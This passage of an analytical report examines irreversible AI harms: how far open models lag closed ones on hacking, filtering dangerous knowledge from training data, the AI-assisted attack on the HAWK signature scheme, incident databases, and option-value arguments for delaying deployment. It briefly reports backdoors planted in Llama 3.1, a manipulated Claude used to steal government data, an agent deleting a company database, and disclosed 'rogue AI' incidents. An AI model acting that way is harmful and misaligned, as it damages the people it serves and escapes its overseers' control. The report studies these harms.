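In the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, two recent open models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

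The estimated lag of open models also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train towards a public test, even by accident, so private tests may be a better guide to performance in real work. The commentator thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, also thought that K3's benchmark results overstated its ability, and guessed that it was about six months behind.

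If the best public model leaked today, an open model of similar general ability would probably follow in three to six months, though it could take ten. A stolen unreleased model would probably matter for longer. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will soon match the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026. But rivals could catch up sooner by studying leaked weights.

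Whether a few months is long enough for defenders depends on what they have to repair. AISI describes the gap as time in which people with access to the best closed models can prepare. Software companies can use it to find and fix flaws, but users also have to install the fixes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the open model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users. Defences against a new disease would take much longer, and people whose photographs are already online can't stop them from being used in deepfakes.

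A release arguably does little harm if equally capable models are already available. Developers sometimes argue the same because they expect somebody else to publish such a model soon. This argument doesn't hold for the first open model to reach a dangerous level, and if every developer relies on it, each release makes the next one seem harmless.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

Because a developer can't add a safeguard to copies it doesn't control, the most durable protection may be to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. A keyword list flagged 8 to 9 per cent of the documents. The stricter of two filters removed every flagged document. The other used a small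 language model to check the flagged documents from the last phase of training and restored the harmless ones. Running this second check on all the data would have taken less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training.

The filtered models showed much less knowledge of biological threats, with no observed loss of ability in unrelated subjects. They remained substantially resistant to learning the missing material even when researchers trained them on it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Safeguards that developers add after training have usually failed within a few hundred steps of further training.

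The filtered models could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it with the question. Anyone who can find the right passage can also read it, which makes this weakness less serious. Adding a second safeguard helped, but none of the defences withstood every combination of attacks. The researchers also tried training models on false information about biological threats, but this sometimes raised their test scores. The test consisted of questions about related science, so it doesn't show whether anyone could use the models to make a weapon.

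Before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro, a far larger model, Moonshot filtered material related to cyberattacks out of the training data so that the model would not extend what freely available models could do. Constantin reports the results of Moonshot's test of the ability to exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
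| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but took away only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Hacking is probably harder to filter out than biology because a model that is good at writing and repairing software has already learned much of what it needs to attack software. Moonshot kept the model below DeepSeek's, which fits its stated aim. If other developers show less restraint, the most dangerous open model will come from one of them.

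### Why people want models that nobody can recall

If a model can't be recalled, nobody can take it away from its users. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, businesses that had built their work around it had to change how they worked, but a business that has downloaded a model can keep it indefinitely. It can also run the model without sending its data to a supplier.

Open weights let outsiders study a model in ways its developer might not. AISI says some safety research, including its own, requires open weights. The experiment that planted backdoors in Llama 3.1 by fine-tuning, for example, was possible because Meta had published the weights. But open weights seldom come with the training data. None of the 16 notable open releases examined in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) included a full account of its data, so outsiders would struggle to check them for poisoned material.

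Open models also put pressure on prices. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid an average of $15.17 per task for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and an estimated $6.12 for the open model GLM-5.2. Releasing a model's weights can also create competition, since other companies may host it. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3 because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Once the weights were public, customers no longer had to wait for Moonshot to use K3.

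Some uses would hardly exist without open models. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves on phones with no signal.

AISI accepts these benefits but says that open release of a highly capable hacking model creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The developer can no longer monitor users, ban them, improve the safeguards on existing copies or withdraw the model. Losing those powers hardly matters for a cassava model, but it matters much more for a model that is better at hacking than any other open one. Many of the benefits would remain if the release were delayed by a few months, which is part of the case for releasing in stages.

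### How HAWK's designers withdrew it in time

Nobody can recall knowledge of a weakness once it is out, but people can sometimes withdraw the flawed system. HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a method for checking that a message or program comes from its supposed sender. It was designed to resist future quantum computers, and NIST was considering it as a US standard. It had survived two years of expert review when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a much better attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

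The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, which existed only as a target for researchers, the expected work of recovering a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38 steps, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reported that this takes less than four hours on a powerful server. The larger versions, meant for real use, remained impractical to attack.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day. Nobody had deployed it, so there were no systems to repair or users to protect.

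Léo Ducas, who co-designed the cryptographic method HAWK, said in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that an attack found with AI's help had not completely broken it. HAWK could be made secure again, but it would then be too inefficient to compete. Keeping the attack secret might not have protected HAWK for long, because Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already worked out most of the route to it, and a human researcher reached similar results later that week.

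Withdrawing an algorithm that is already in use takes far longer. In 2005 researchers published a weakness in SHA-1, which websites relied on to prove their identity. Major browsers accepted it for that purpose until 2017, and NIST has given US government agencies until the end of 2030 to stop using it altogether.

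## How often does each kind of harm appear in incident databases?

HAWK's clean withdrawal may be unusual, but nobody has counted such cases. The nearest thing to a count of AI harms comes from databases of reported incidents. In the best-documented one, between 11 and 74 per cent of recent records describe harm that people could quickly correct. The range is wide mainly because scams and fake political videos are hard to classify. Between 3 and 17 per cent of these records describe harm that accumulates slowly. Its true share is probably higher, because slow harm often involves no specific event that could be reported.

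### What each database counts

The AI Incident Database (AIID) defines an incident as an event in which an AI system is implicated in alleged harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment. Anyone can submit a news article or other document, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system that helped cause it, actual or narrowly avoided harm, and adequate evidence. For example, an event in which a bank clerk stops a customer from sending money to a scammer who is using a cloned voice belongs in the database as near harm. Later articles, lawsuits and recalls about the same event go into the existing record.

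The OECD's monitor relies on automation, taking articles from the news service Event Registry and using an AI system to explain why each event is an incident (harm has occurred) or a hazard (harm could plausibly follow). In mid-November 2026 the OECD listed about 19,051 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times as many as AIID. The difference comes from how the two databases search and what they accept, since both cover events in the same world.

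AIAAIC, which Charlie Pownall started in 2019, covers "AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and controversies". Its scope is broader than AIID's because it includes controversies without a specific harmful event and automation as simple as Robodebt's arithmetic.

According to MIT, its AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort AIID's records by cause, type of risk and severity of harm. The tracker doesn't collect incidents of its own, so if it shows the same pattern as AIID, it adds no independent evidence that the pattern is real.

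| Database | Who selects the entries | What it covers | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Human editors, from submissions and their own searches | Specific events with harm or near harm | Numbers had reached 1828 by mid-November 2026 |
| OECD monitor | Software, from news articles | Incidents and hazards | About 19,051 in mid-November 2026 |
| AIAAIC | Human editors and contributors | Incidents and controversies, including simple automation | 1,060 complete entries by December 2024 |
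| MIT tracker | Nobody, because it reuses AIID's records | The same events as AIID, with added labels | 1,498 on 10 June 2026 |

The other collections overlap too. AIID and the OECD both list the deletion of PocketOS's database, for instance, so adding their totals would count it twice.

### No standard field for reversibility

None of the four databases appears to have a field that records whether anyone could undo the harm. AIID's main fields cover the event, its date, the system, its developer and deployer, and who was harmed. The OECD lets users filter by the type and level of harm. AIAAIC's categories describe what kind of harm occurred. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) describes the MIT tracker's fields in detail. The version it covers rated each incident's severity for ten kinds of harm, separately for direct, indirect and inferred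 harm. That makes 30 severity ratings per incident, but none for reversibility.

Paeth and colleagues, who work on one of these databases, note that a 2023 OECD report listed reversibility among the possible dimensions of harm.

Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) came close to measuring reversibility in an early study that rated the severity of 99 incidents from AIID. It put 46 of them in the lowest category, for harm that was negligible and easily remedied. Those 46 would count as quickly corrected, but the category combined the size of the harm with the ease of repair, so it excluded serious harms that people fully repaired. The sample also predates the recent wave of chatbots, deepfakes and AI agents, so it is useful mainly as history.

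AIID's list of responses to incidents might also help identify which harms were repaired. Atherton and McGregor distinguish containment, such as suspending a system, from correction, such as restoring an account, and redress, such as paying compensation. These correspond roughly to stopping the source, restoration and compensation. But Popchanovska and colleagues stress that a recorded response doesn't show that anyone repaired the harm.

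Any estimate of how many harms were reversible therefore depends on a rule for converting the databases' categories into classes of reversibility.

### Sorting 257 records into four classes

AIID's regular roundups are useful here because they group new records by theme. Atherton sorted 109 records added from February to April 2026 into eleven groups and another 148 added from May to July into ten. Combining similar groups gives ten themes covering all 257 records.

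The conversion assigns each theme to one of the four classes of harm under two assumptions, low and high. Under the low assumption, a theme goes in the class where less of the harm lasts or grows, and under the high assumption, it goes in the class where more of it plausibly does.

| Theme | Records | Low assumption | High assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams | 49 | Quickly corrected | Fast but permanent |
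| Political manipulation | 41 | Quickly corrected | Compounding |
| Errors in formal records | 29 | Quickly corrected | Quickly corrected |
| Physical systems | 25 | Quickly corrected | Fast but permanent |
| Privacy and likeness | 24 | Quickly corrected | Fast but permanent |
| Agents and cybersecurity | 23 | Quickly corrected | Fast but permanent |
| Sexual imagery | 23 | Fast but permanent | Compounding |
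| Chatbot harms | 20 | Fast but permanent | Slowly accumulating |
| Public-sector decisions | 15 | Fast but permanent | Slowly accumulating |
| Economic harms and gambling | 8 | Slowly accumulating | Slowly accumulating |

Adding up the records in each class gives these totals.

| Class | Low assumption | High assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Quickly corrected | 49 + 41 + 29 + 25 + 24 + 23 = 191 (74%) | 29 (11%) |
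| Fast but permanent | 23 + 20 + 15 = 58 (23%) | 49 + 25 + 24 + 23 = 121 (47%) |
| Slowly accumulating | 8 (3%) | 20 + 15 + 8 = 43 (17%) |
| Compounding | 0 | 41 + 23 = 64 (25%) |

Reclassifying scams alone would shift 19 percentage points from one class to another. A bank can refund stolen money, but scammers rarely return it, and many victims never get a refund. Of the 27 scam titles from May to July, at most nine indicate that someone lost money, and many describe fake advertisements. Ten of the 22 scam records from the earlier batch concern health products, including supposed cures for joint pain and high blood pressure, and a refund would not undo any harm from putting off proper treatment.

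Political manipulation accounts for another 16 points. Fact-checkers can expose a fake video within hours, and most people may soon forget it, but reposts may reach people who never see the correction. Some campaigns contain no single falsehood to correct. In Bulgaria, a network of allegedly fake profiles with AI-generated faces promoted a party's posts before an election.

Errors in formal records count as quickly corrected under both assumptions because a court can strike a false citation and a publisher can withdraw an article. Exceptions include the case of a Florida woman who was reportedly jailed after her ex-boyfriend submitted a fabricated screenshot of a text message as evidence.

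Of the 18 titles in the physical systems theme from May to July, six mention someone being hit, injured or killed, including a patient who had a stroke after surgery with an AI navigation system. Most of the others involve damaged property, such as a bus shelter that a delivery robot smashed into, or a vehicle in the wrong place. If the same proportion held for all 25 records in the theme, about eight would involve possible lasting injury, compared with none under the low assumption and 25 under the high one.

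The privacy theme includes both a city's AI-generated flyer, which officials can replace, and Grok's reported disclosure of an adult performer's legal name, which nobody can make secret again. The agent and cybersecurity records include the databases recovered at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, but also the theft of Mexican government data using a manipulated version of Claude.

Sexual images can persist as copies or lead people to make more copies and new fakes. The chatbot theme includes several deaths, which are permanent under any assumption, but also a Chinese chatbot that insulted a user. For chatbots, the high assumption is that harms accumulate slowly, because dependence and delusions can develop over months. Harms from public-sector decisions also vary. A wrongful arrest or a deadly military strike does permanent harm at once, while a surveillance system can add to its records every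 day.

Classifying each record separately would produce a narrower range than classifying whole themes. People would still disagree about some records, because they often can't tell from a scam report whether the victim was repaid.

These totals stop at July 2026. A roundup for August to October appeared on 6 November, and by the middle of that month the AI Incident Database had assigned incident numbers up to 1828, about 210 more than at the end of July. Adding these later incidents could noticeably change the shares.

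### What the MIT counts add

The version of the MIT tracker that Giudici and colleagues used divides AIID's incidents into seven domains.

| Domain | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors | 567 | 37.9% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 314 | 21.0% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 243 | 16.2% |
| Misinformation | 196 | 13.1% |
| Privacy and security | 112 | 7.5% |
| Human-computer interaction | 42 | 2.8% |
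| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 24 | 1.6% |

The last two domains come closest to the slow harms. Human-computer interaction includes overreliance on AI and the loss of human autonomy, and the socioeconomic domain includes worse jobs, inequality and the concentration of power. Together they account for 66 of the 1,498 incidents, or 4.4 per cent. That is close to the 3 per cent of recent records that count as slow under the low assumption. However, both figures come from AIID, so the similarity doesn't confirm either.

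The two domains are also only a rough proxy. They can include sudden events, such as when a user follows a chatbot's dangerous advice and is injured the same day. Slow harms can fall under other domains. A hiring tool that ranks one group lower for years belongs under discrimination, and a camera that gradually builds a record of drivers' movements belongs under privacy.

The shares can also change while the number of slow harms stays the same. MIT reports that fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up a growing proportion of incidents each year from 2021 to 2025. If a database gains 100 scam records and no others, every other category's share falls, even if dependence and lost skills are as common as before. The classifications by MIT's language model match expert consensus about as closely as two experts' classifications match each other, but MIT still advises treating the patterns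 as indicative.

### Why a share of reports is not a rate of harm

Incident databases can't tell us the rate of each kind of harm because they don't include the number of journeys, conversations or decisions in which harm could have occurred. The records from May to July include seven incidents involving Waymo's robotaxis and three involving Zoox's, but Waymo runs a much larger service, so we can't tell from these counts whose cars are safer. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers against such comparisons without a sound measure of exposure.

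Records also differ in how much harm they cover. In March 2026, two delivery robots from different companies crashed into Chicago bus shelters two days apart, and each crash has its own record. A Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly used AI to disguise voices and defrauded more than 20,000 people has one record too. Measured by victims, the scam would outweigh most of the database. The editors may also create one record for a campaign and another for an important event within it, so some harm can appear twice.

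News coverage determines much of what gets into the database. Atherton told TIME that journalists cover only some real incidents and that people don't submit all of those. Incidents are easier to find when they involve famous companies or wealthy countries, or when they are strange or dramatic. A rise in reported incidents can also reflect growing interest in AI. The OECD says that incidents have received more media attention lately but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

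Editors' choices also affect how often each kind of harm appears. After seeing reports of AI-generated media around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched local news for earlier cases that the international press had missed. Judging by their titles, 14 of the 25 political records from May to July concern Kosovo. Without them, political manipulation would fall from 16 per cent of the 257 records to 11 per cent. The search improved the database by adding real incidents, but a similar search for cases of lost skills or dependence might have changed the shares just as much in another direction.

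A simple correction shows how far the reported share of slow harms could be from the true one. The low assumption gives 8 slow records and 249 others. If a harm of any other kind is k times as likely to enter the database as a slow one, the true share of slow harms is

8k / (8k + 249)

The share is the reported 3 per cent if k = 1, 24 per cent if k = 10, and 62 per cent if k = 50. Nobody has measured k, and doing so would be hard without first finding the slow harms by some other method.

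The database also omits many of the most easily corrected errors. If a chatbot gives a wrong answer and nobody relies on it, AIID's editors usually treat it as a product error rather than an incident. The same applies to a false citation that a lawyer catches in a private draft. The true share of harms that are quickly corrected therefore depends heavily on whether these errors count as harms.

### How long incidents take to enter the record

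The AI Incident Database publishes a chart of reporting lag, which its *Apps and Summaries* defines as the time between an incident's date and the publication of its first report. The measure excludes the time editors take to find the report and add it to the database. The incident dates in the May-to-July roundup give a rough idea of the total delay from incident to database entry.

| Date of incident | Records added May–July 2026 | Share |
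|---|---|---|
| May to July 2026 | 56 | 38% |
| January to April 2026 | 35 | 24% |
| Before 2026 | 53 | 36% |
| No date given | 4 | 3% |

More than a third of the incidents had happened in an earlier year. The oldest are dated 1 January 2020, which looks like a placeholder for an uncertain date. Some of the delay comes from searches of old news, so the table doesn't show how long a typical incident takes to become public.

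Detection delay ends when someone able to act recognises the harm, so it differs from both kinds of lag. A company may know about a problem long before a journalist does, or learn of it from the journalist's article. The published measure is weakest for harms that are hard to date. When editors can't establish when something happened, they may use the date of the first public report, which makes the calculated lag zero even if the harm had been going on for years.

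Even companies that closely monitor their own systems can take months to discover or disclose an incident. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two incidents that it rated "critical" and that had happened months earlier (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Many other cases may remain private. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which models had behaved unexpectedly. Most of these episodes may have harmed nobody, but they far outnumber the 23 public records on agents and cybersecurity.

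Because of these delays, recent years always show fewer incidents than they will later. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* warns that AIID's totals for past years continue to change. The undercount is largest for harms that take longest to become public. If one kind of harm takes a month to become public and another takes five years, a count made at the end of 2026 will include most of the first kind from that year and almost none of the second.

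Compulsory reporting could reduce the delay for events that companies already know about, but even a strict legal duty would not help much with harms they have not noticed. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* proposes combining compulsory reporting with other kinds in a shared, standard format. But *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that AI incident reporting had not yet been widely adopted.

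### Harms without a date or a known victim

The Polish colonoscopy study shows why some harms can't be reported as incidents. At their earlier detection rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 examinations they later did without AI. If AI caused the whole drop in detection, which the study could not establish, about 39 patients left with growths that their doctors would otherwise have found. Nobody could identify those patients, and each examination looked normal, so nobody had a reason to report one.

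AIID's rules would exclude this result from its incident collection. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to classify a study as an "issue", AIID's term for a hazard or concern, if it reports a pattern without identifying particular cases. They apply the same rule to statistical differences in prices, rankings or surveillance when nobody can trace the individual decisions. This makes sense for a database of events, since a vague claim about society would be hard to compare with a car crash. It also means that deskilling's absence from the incident list is not evidence that it is rare.

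Incident databases can also miss dependence. However many people lose access to a service, an outage counts as an incident only if someone documents a serious consequence, such as an interruption to emergency care. The Cloudflare failure, which showed that many users depend on ChatGPT and Claude, would not qualify because of inconvenience alone.

The slow harms that do enter incident databases often look like events that lasted a single day. One AIID record describes a four-year campaign in which someone used AI-generated images to deceive a Welsh teenager, but its only date is 13 July 2026. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Historical Photos Spread Misinformation Online* (2024) describes a broad and continuing change in what people can find online, but is listed under 16 October 2024.

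In 2024, Paeth and colleagues described harms that emerge only across thousands of people and may be impossible to see in any one person's case. AIID included some of these harms at the time, though its editors found them especially hard to analyse and compare. Most slow harms never receive as much attention as the Dutch benefits scandal, which is in the database partly because courts, journalists and a parliamentary inquiry had already connected years of separate decisions.

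### How to measure slow harm directly

To measure a slow harm, researchers have to check for it regularly instead of waiting for someone to report it. The right method depends on what is accumulating.

| Harm | What to measure repeatedly | What the result would show |
|---|---|---|
| Lost skills | Unaided performance of the same people, alongside a group that doesn't use AI | How much skill people lose, and whether it returns with practice |
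| Dependence | Surveys, and planned periods without AI | What people can't do when the system is gone |
| Polluted training data | Random samples of web pages, and the same factual questions put to each new model | Whether false or machine-made text is spreading |
| Leaked models | Known copies, altered versions and downloads | How far a model has spread since its release |
| Fake sexual images | Searches for known images weeks and months after removal | Whether new copies appear faster than sites delete them |
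| Wrong automated decisions | A random sample that experts decide again | The share of decisions that are wrong, including those nobody appealed |

An audit of automated decisions can produce a true rate because the auditors know how many decisions they sampled. Suppose an agency makes 200,000 decisions a year with an AI system, and experts recheck 1,000 chosen at random and find 30 errors, or 3 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1.9 to 4.1 per cent, so the system probably makes between 3,900 and 8,100 wrong decisions a year. An incident database might include one of these errors if the person affected went to a newspaper. Auditors can also find errors that the victims don't know about, and the agency can run the audit in the system's first month.

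Repeated measurements can also show whether a harm is growing, because they give an estimate of (1 − d + g), the growth factor in the stock equation. If investigators find 400 copies of a fake image just after the app that made it closes, and 360 a month later, the monthly factor is 360/400, or 0.9, so the harm is shrinking by a tenth each month. If the second count is 440, the factor is 1.1, and the harm is still growing despite the closure. Two counts can't separate d from g, so they don't show whether a falling number comes from slow copying or fast removal. The estimate is also reliable only if investigators search equally hard both times.

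Each of these methods has weaknesses. People who answer surveys may misjudge their own dependence. Download counts miss private copies of a model and include downloads that are never used. Detectors of AI-written text make mistakes, so it helps to track specific markers too, such as the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". Skill tests may not resemble real work.

They also cost more than collecting news articles. If a hospital starts testing its doctors' unaided skill two years after introducing AI, it can measure only the changes that occur after testing begins.

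## When should the risk of lasting harm delay or limit a deployment?

A hospital that wants to know how AI affects its doctors' unaided skill has to test them before it introduces the system, which may delay its introduction. During the delay, patients go without whatever help the system would have given. Delaying is most likely to be worthwhile if the hospital could not undo a bad decision and will learn something useful in the meantime.

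### Option value

The basic argument for delay comes from two economics papers about land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) is about when to develop a natural area whose future value is uncertain. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) uses the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. If planners wait, they can still build the road later, but if they fell the trees and then discover how valuable the forest was, they can't get it back. As long as they expect to learn more, waiting has a value of its own, which economists call option value.

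A plain comparison of expected costs and benefits omits this value. Planners who rely on one replace each uncertain outcome with its average and choose what looks best today, ignoring what they might learn later. Henry showed that this leads to irreversible decisions too often, even when planners don't mind risk. But as the OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out, delay gains nothing if no further information can settle the question.

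### A deployment decision in two periods

In an invented example, an AI system brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 20% chance that it also causes a harm of 40 in each period of use, and whether it does becomes known after the first period. A period of use is therefore worth 10 if the system is harmless and −30 if it is harmful, so its expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2.

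The table multiplies each period-two outcome by its probability.

| Choice | Period one | Period two, if harmless | Period two, if harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, with the ability to stop | 2 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Deploy now, with no way to stop | 2 | 8 | 0.2 × (−30) = −6 | 4 |
| Wait, and the answer arrives anyway | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Wait, when only use reveals the answer | 0 | 8 | −6 | 2 |
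| Irreversible trial at one-tenth scale that reveals the answer | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 | 8 | 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6 | 7.6 |

Deploying the system yields an average gain of 2 per period, so deploying at once is right if the operator can stop it. If the operator can't stop it but will learn whether it is beneficial even without deploying it, waiting is worth twice as much as deploying.

Economists measure the option value in this example differently. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) compares waiting with and without the new information, which gives 8 − 2 = 6, the expected loss that the information avoids. The OECD compares waiting with the best choice for someone who must commit today, which gives 8 − 4 = 4. Both methods lead to the same decision.

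Fisher and Hanemann also stress that an irreversible action can still be worth taking. If the benefit in period one were 15 instead of 10, perhaps because patients urgently need the system, irreversible deployment would be worth 9, while waiting would still be worth 8. With the original benefits, deploying at once is better than waiting if the probability of harm is below one in seven.

Often nobody can give a reliable probability. A break-even figure is useful even then, because people who can't agree on a probability may still agree that it is well above or below one in seven. It is more useful than choosing whatever avoids the worst outcome, which *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* describes as a temptation in such cases. In the example, that would mean never deploying without proof of safety, however unlikely the harm.

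The example also assumes that stopping the system ends the harm. If the harm from period one still causes a loss of 40 in period two, even after the operator has withdrawn the system, deploying now is worth 2 + 8 − 0.2 × 40 = 2, much less than waiting. Being able to stop the system therefore justifies early deployment only if little harm continues afterward.

### What the small trial assumes

The trial is worth almost as much as waiting if the answer will arrive without deployment, and far more than waiting if only use can reveal it. But the trial's value of 7.6 depends on the harm appearing within one period at one-tenth of full scale. If the harm takes longer to appear, the operator knows no more in period two than before the trial. Full deployment is then worth 2 on average, so the trial and the later deployment are together worth 2.2.

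The trial also has to stay small. If a harmful system spreads to everyone despite the limit, the loss in period two is 6 instead of 0.6, and the trial is again worth only 2.2. LLaMA spread beyond Meta's limited release within about a week.

Even a harm that appears quickly can escape a small trial. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that the probability of detecting a harm equals the scale of adoption. A one-tenth trial of a harmful system then has a 10 per cent chance of exposing it. Applied to the example, this gives

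0.2 + 8 − 0.2 × 0.9 × 30 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 3 = 2.74

The first amount subtracted, 5.4, is the expected loss from missing the harm and deploying the system to everyone. Under this assumption, the best irreversible trial would cover two-thirds of full scale and be worth only about 4.7.

### Slower adoption or faster learning

Economists who apply these ideas to AI disagree about whether the prospect of learning favours delay. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, argue for slow adoption. In their model, a new technology grows faster than the old one and can spread to every sector of the economy, but it may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, some sectors can't switch back. A sector should adopt the technology once its immediate gain exceeds

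μ × λ × η × L

where μ is the current probability that the technology is of the disastrous kind, λ is the rate at which such a disaster arrives, η is the chance that the sector can't switch back, and L is the expected loss from being unable to.

Each year without a disaster lowers μ, the estimated probability that the technology will eventually cause one. In their illustration, μ starts at 20 per cent, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, μ has fallen to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent. Adoption should therefore begin slowly and speed up later. If a disaster would do damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and there is a 50 per cent chance of being unable to switch back to the old technology, full adoption takes about 40 years when the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster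 than the old one, and almost 60 years when it grows 1.8 points faster.

A more promising technology should spread more slowly, but only if its damages are large. Those damages grow along with the technology's abilities, while a short delay sacrifices little compared with the enormous benefits still to come. Where a sector's damages are smaller than its output, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

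Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. The sectors that would harm society most may adopt first if little of that harm falls on their companies. A rule that bars the most dangerous uses until a later date can change this order, while a uniform tax on using the technology only slows adoption across all sectors.

The 40- and 60-year figures depend on a handful of chosen numbers, so they are not forecasts. They also depend on the assumption that society learns at the same rate however few people use the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which society discovers harms only through use.

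If adoption is reversible, learning by doing favours faster adoption, even for some pessimists. In the two-period example, a regulator who ignored learning would allow the system only if the probability of harm were below 25 per cent. If full use reveals whether the system is harmful and the regulator can then stop it, deployment is worthwhile up to a probability of 40 per cent, because the information is useful enough in period two to justify the expected loss in period one. If adoption is irreversible, learning by doing makes optimists more cautious but can still give pessimists a reason to try the system on a limited scale.

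Much of the disagreement about delaying deployment is over whether people can learn about a system's harms without deploying it. Fisher and Hanemann treat this as an empirical question. An oil company may have to drill to learn whether a field contains oil, but biologists can study a forest's plants without felling it. AI resembles both cases. Testers can learn in a laboratory whether a model will help someone attack a computer network, but OpenAI's tests missed GPT-4o's flattery, which users noticed within days. Gans suggests that laboratory tests are better at detecting a system's direct effects than at showing how people change their behaviour in response to it.

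*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) covers learning both by use and by the passage of time, and allows for side effects that need both to become visible. It recommends an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a company can scale up a technology in each period and changes as evidence arrives. This limit gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know how much the company knows or how far its interests differ from society's. If the number of possible scales is finite, it is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. To set the limit, the regulator still has to judge how likely and how serious the harm is.

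### What gradual release can teach

AI companies often defend early public release by arguing that users try things testers would never think of, and that schools, employers and governments have time to adjust if abilities arrive in small steps. OpenAI followed this approach with GPT-2, an early text generator that it published in four sizes between February and November 2019. It looked for misuse between releases and published the largest version after finding no strong evidence of it. Anyone could keep the files, so OpenAI could not have undone any of these releases.

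Releasing a system to more people is a good way to find harms that are rare but appear quickly. If a fault injures one user in 10,000 on the first day, a trial with 1,000 people has about a 10 per cent chance of revealing it, and a trial with 100,000 people will almost certainly reveal it.

Extra users don't help in the same way if every case takes years to develop. Suppose a harm has a constant monthly chance of becoming visible and takes three years on average to appear. A three-month trial has about an 8 per cent chance of revealing it. If the probability of such a harm was 20 per cent before the trial, seeing no problems should lower it only to about 18.7 per cent, so the trial is weak evidence of safety. Similarly, the GPT-2 releases could not have shown how machine-written text would affect the web years later.

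Wide release can also make harm harder to measure. If every hospital introduces the same system in the same year, researchers have no unexposed doctors for comparison. Releasing it to hospitals gradually, in random order, solves this problem. For example, a health service with 20 hospitals could draw lots to choose ten that receive the system two years before the others, and test doctors' unaided skill at all 20 from the start. Two years may still be too short, but the service would learn more than from a simultaneous launch.

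### Losses caused by waiting

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein supports paying for the option to prevent an irreversible harm later. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* he adds that sometimes every choice can lead to irreversible harm. If driverless cars cause fewer injuries than human drivers, some people will die during a delay who would otherwise have lived. The OECD notes the same difficulty in climate policy. A government that waits for better science avoids spending money it can't recover, but warming continues in the meantime.

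*Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010) also distinguishes two kinds of irreversible loss. One removes flexibility, as when a company signs a ten-year contract with an AI supplier, and the other destroys something unique. The company can put a price on its contract, but the 40 in the two-period example would be much harder to agree on if it represented deaths.

Supporters of regulation often appeal to a precautionary principle, and its opponents to an innovation principle. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) argues that moderate versions of the two are compatible if people fully count the losses from both wrongly restricting a technology and wrongly allowing it. That is reasonable, but the losses from delay can be easier to measure than those from deployment. For example, a regulator can estimate how many scans a delayed system would have read, but the skills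 that doctors might lose by using it remain largely unmeasured.

### When review and reversal cannot replace prevention

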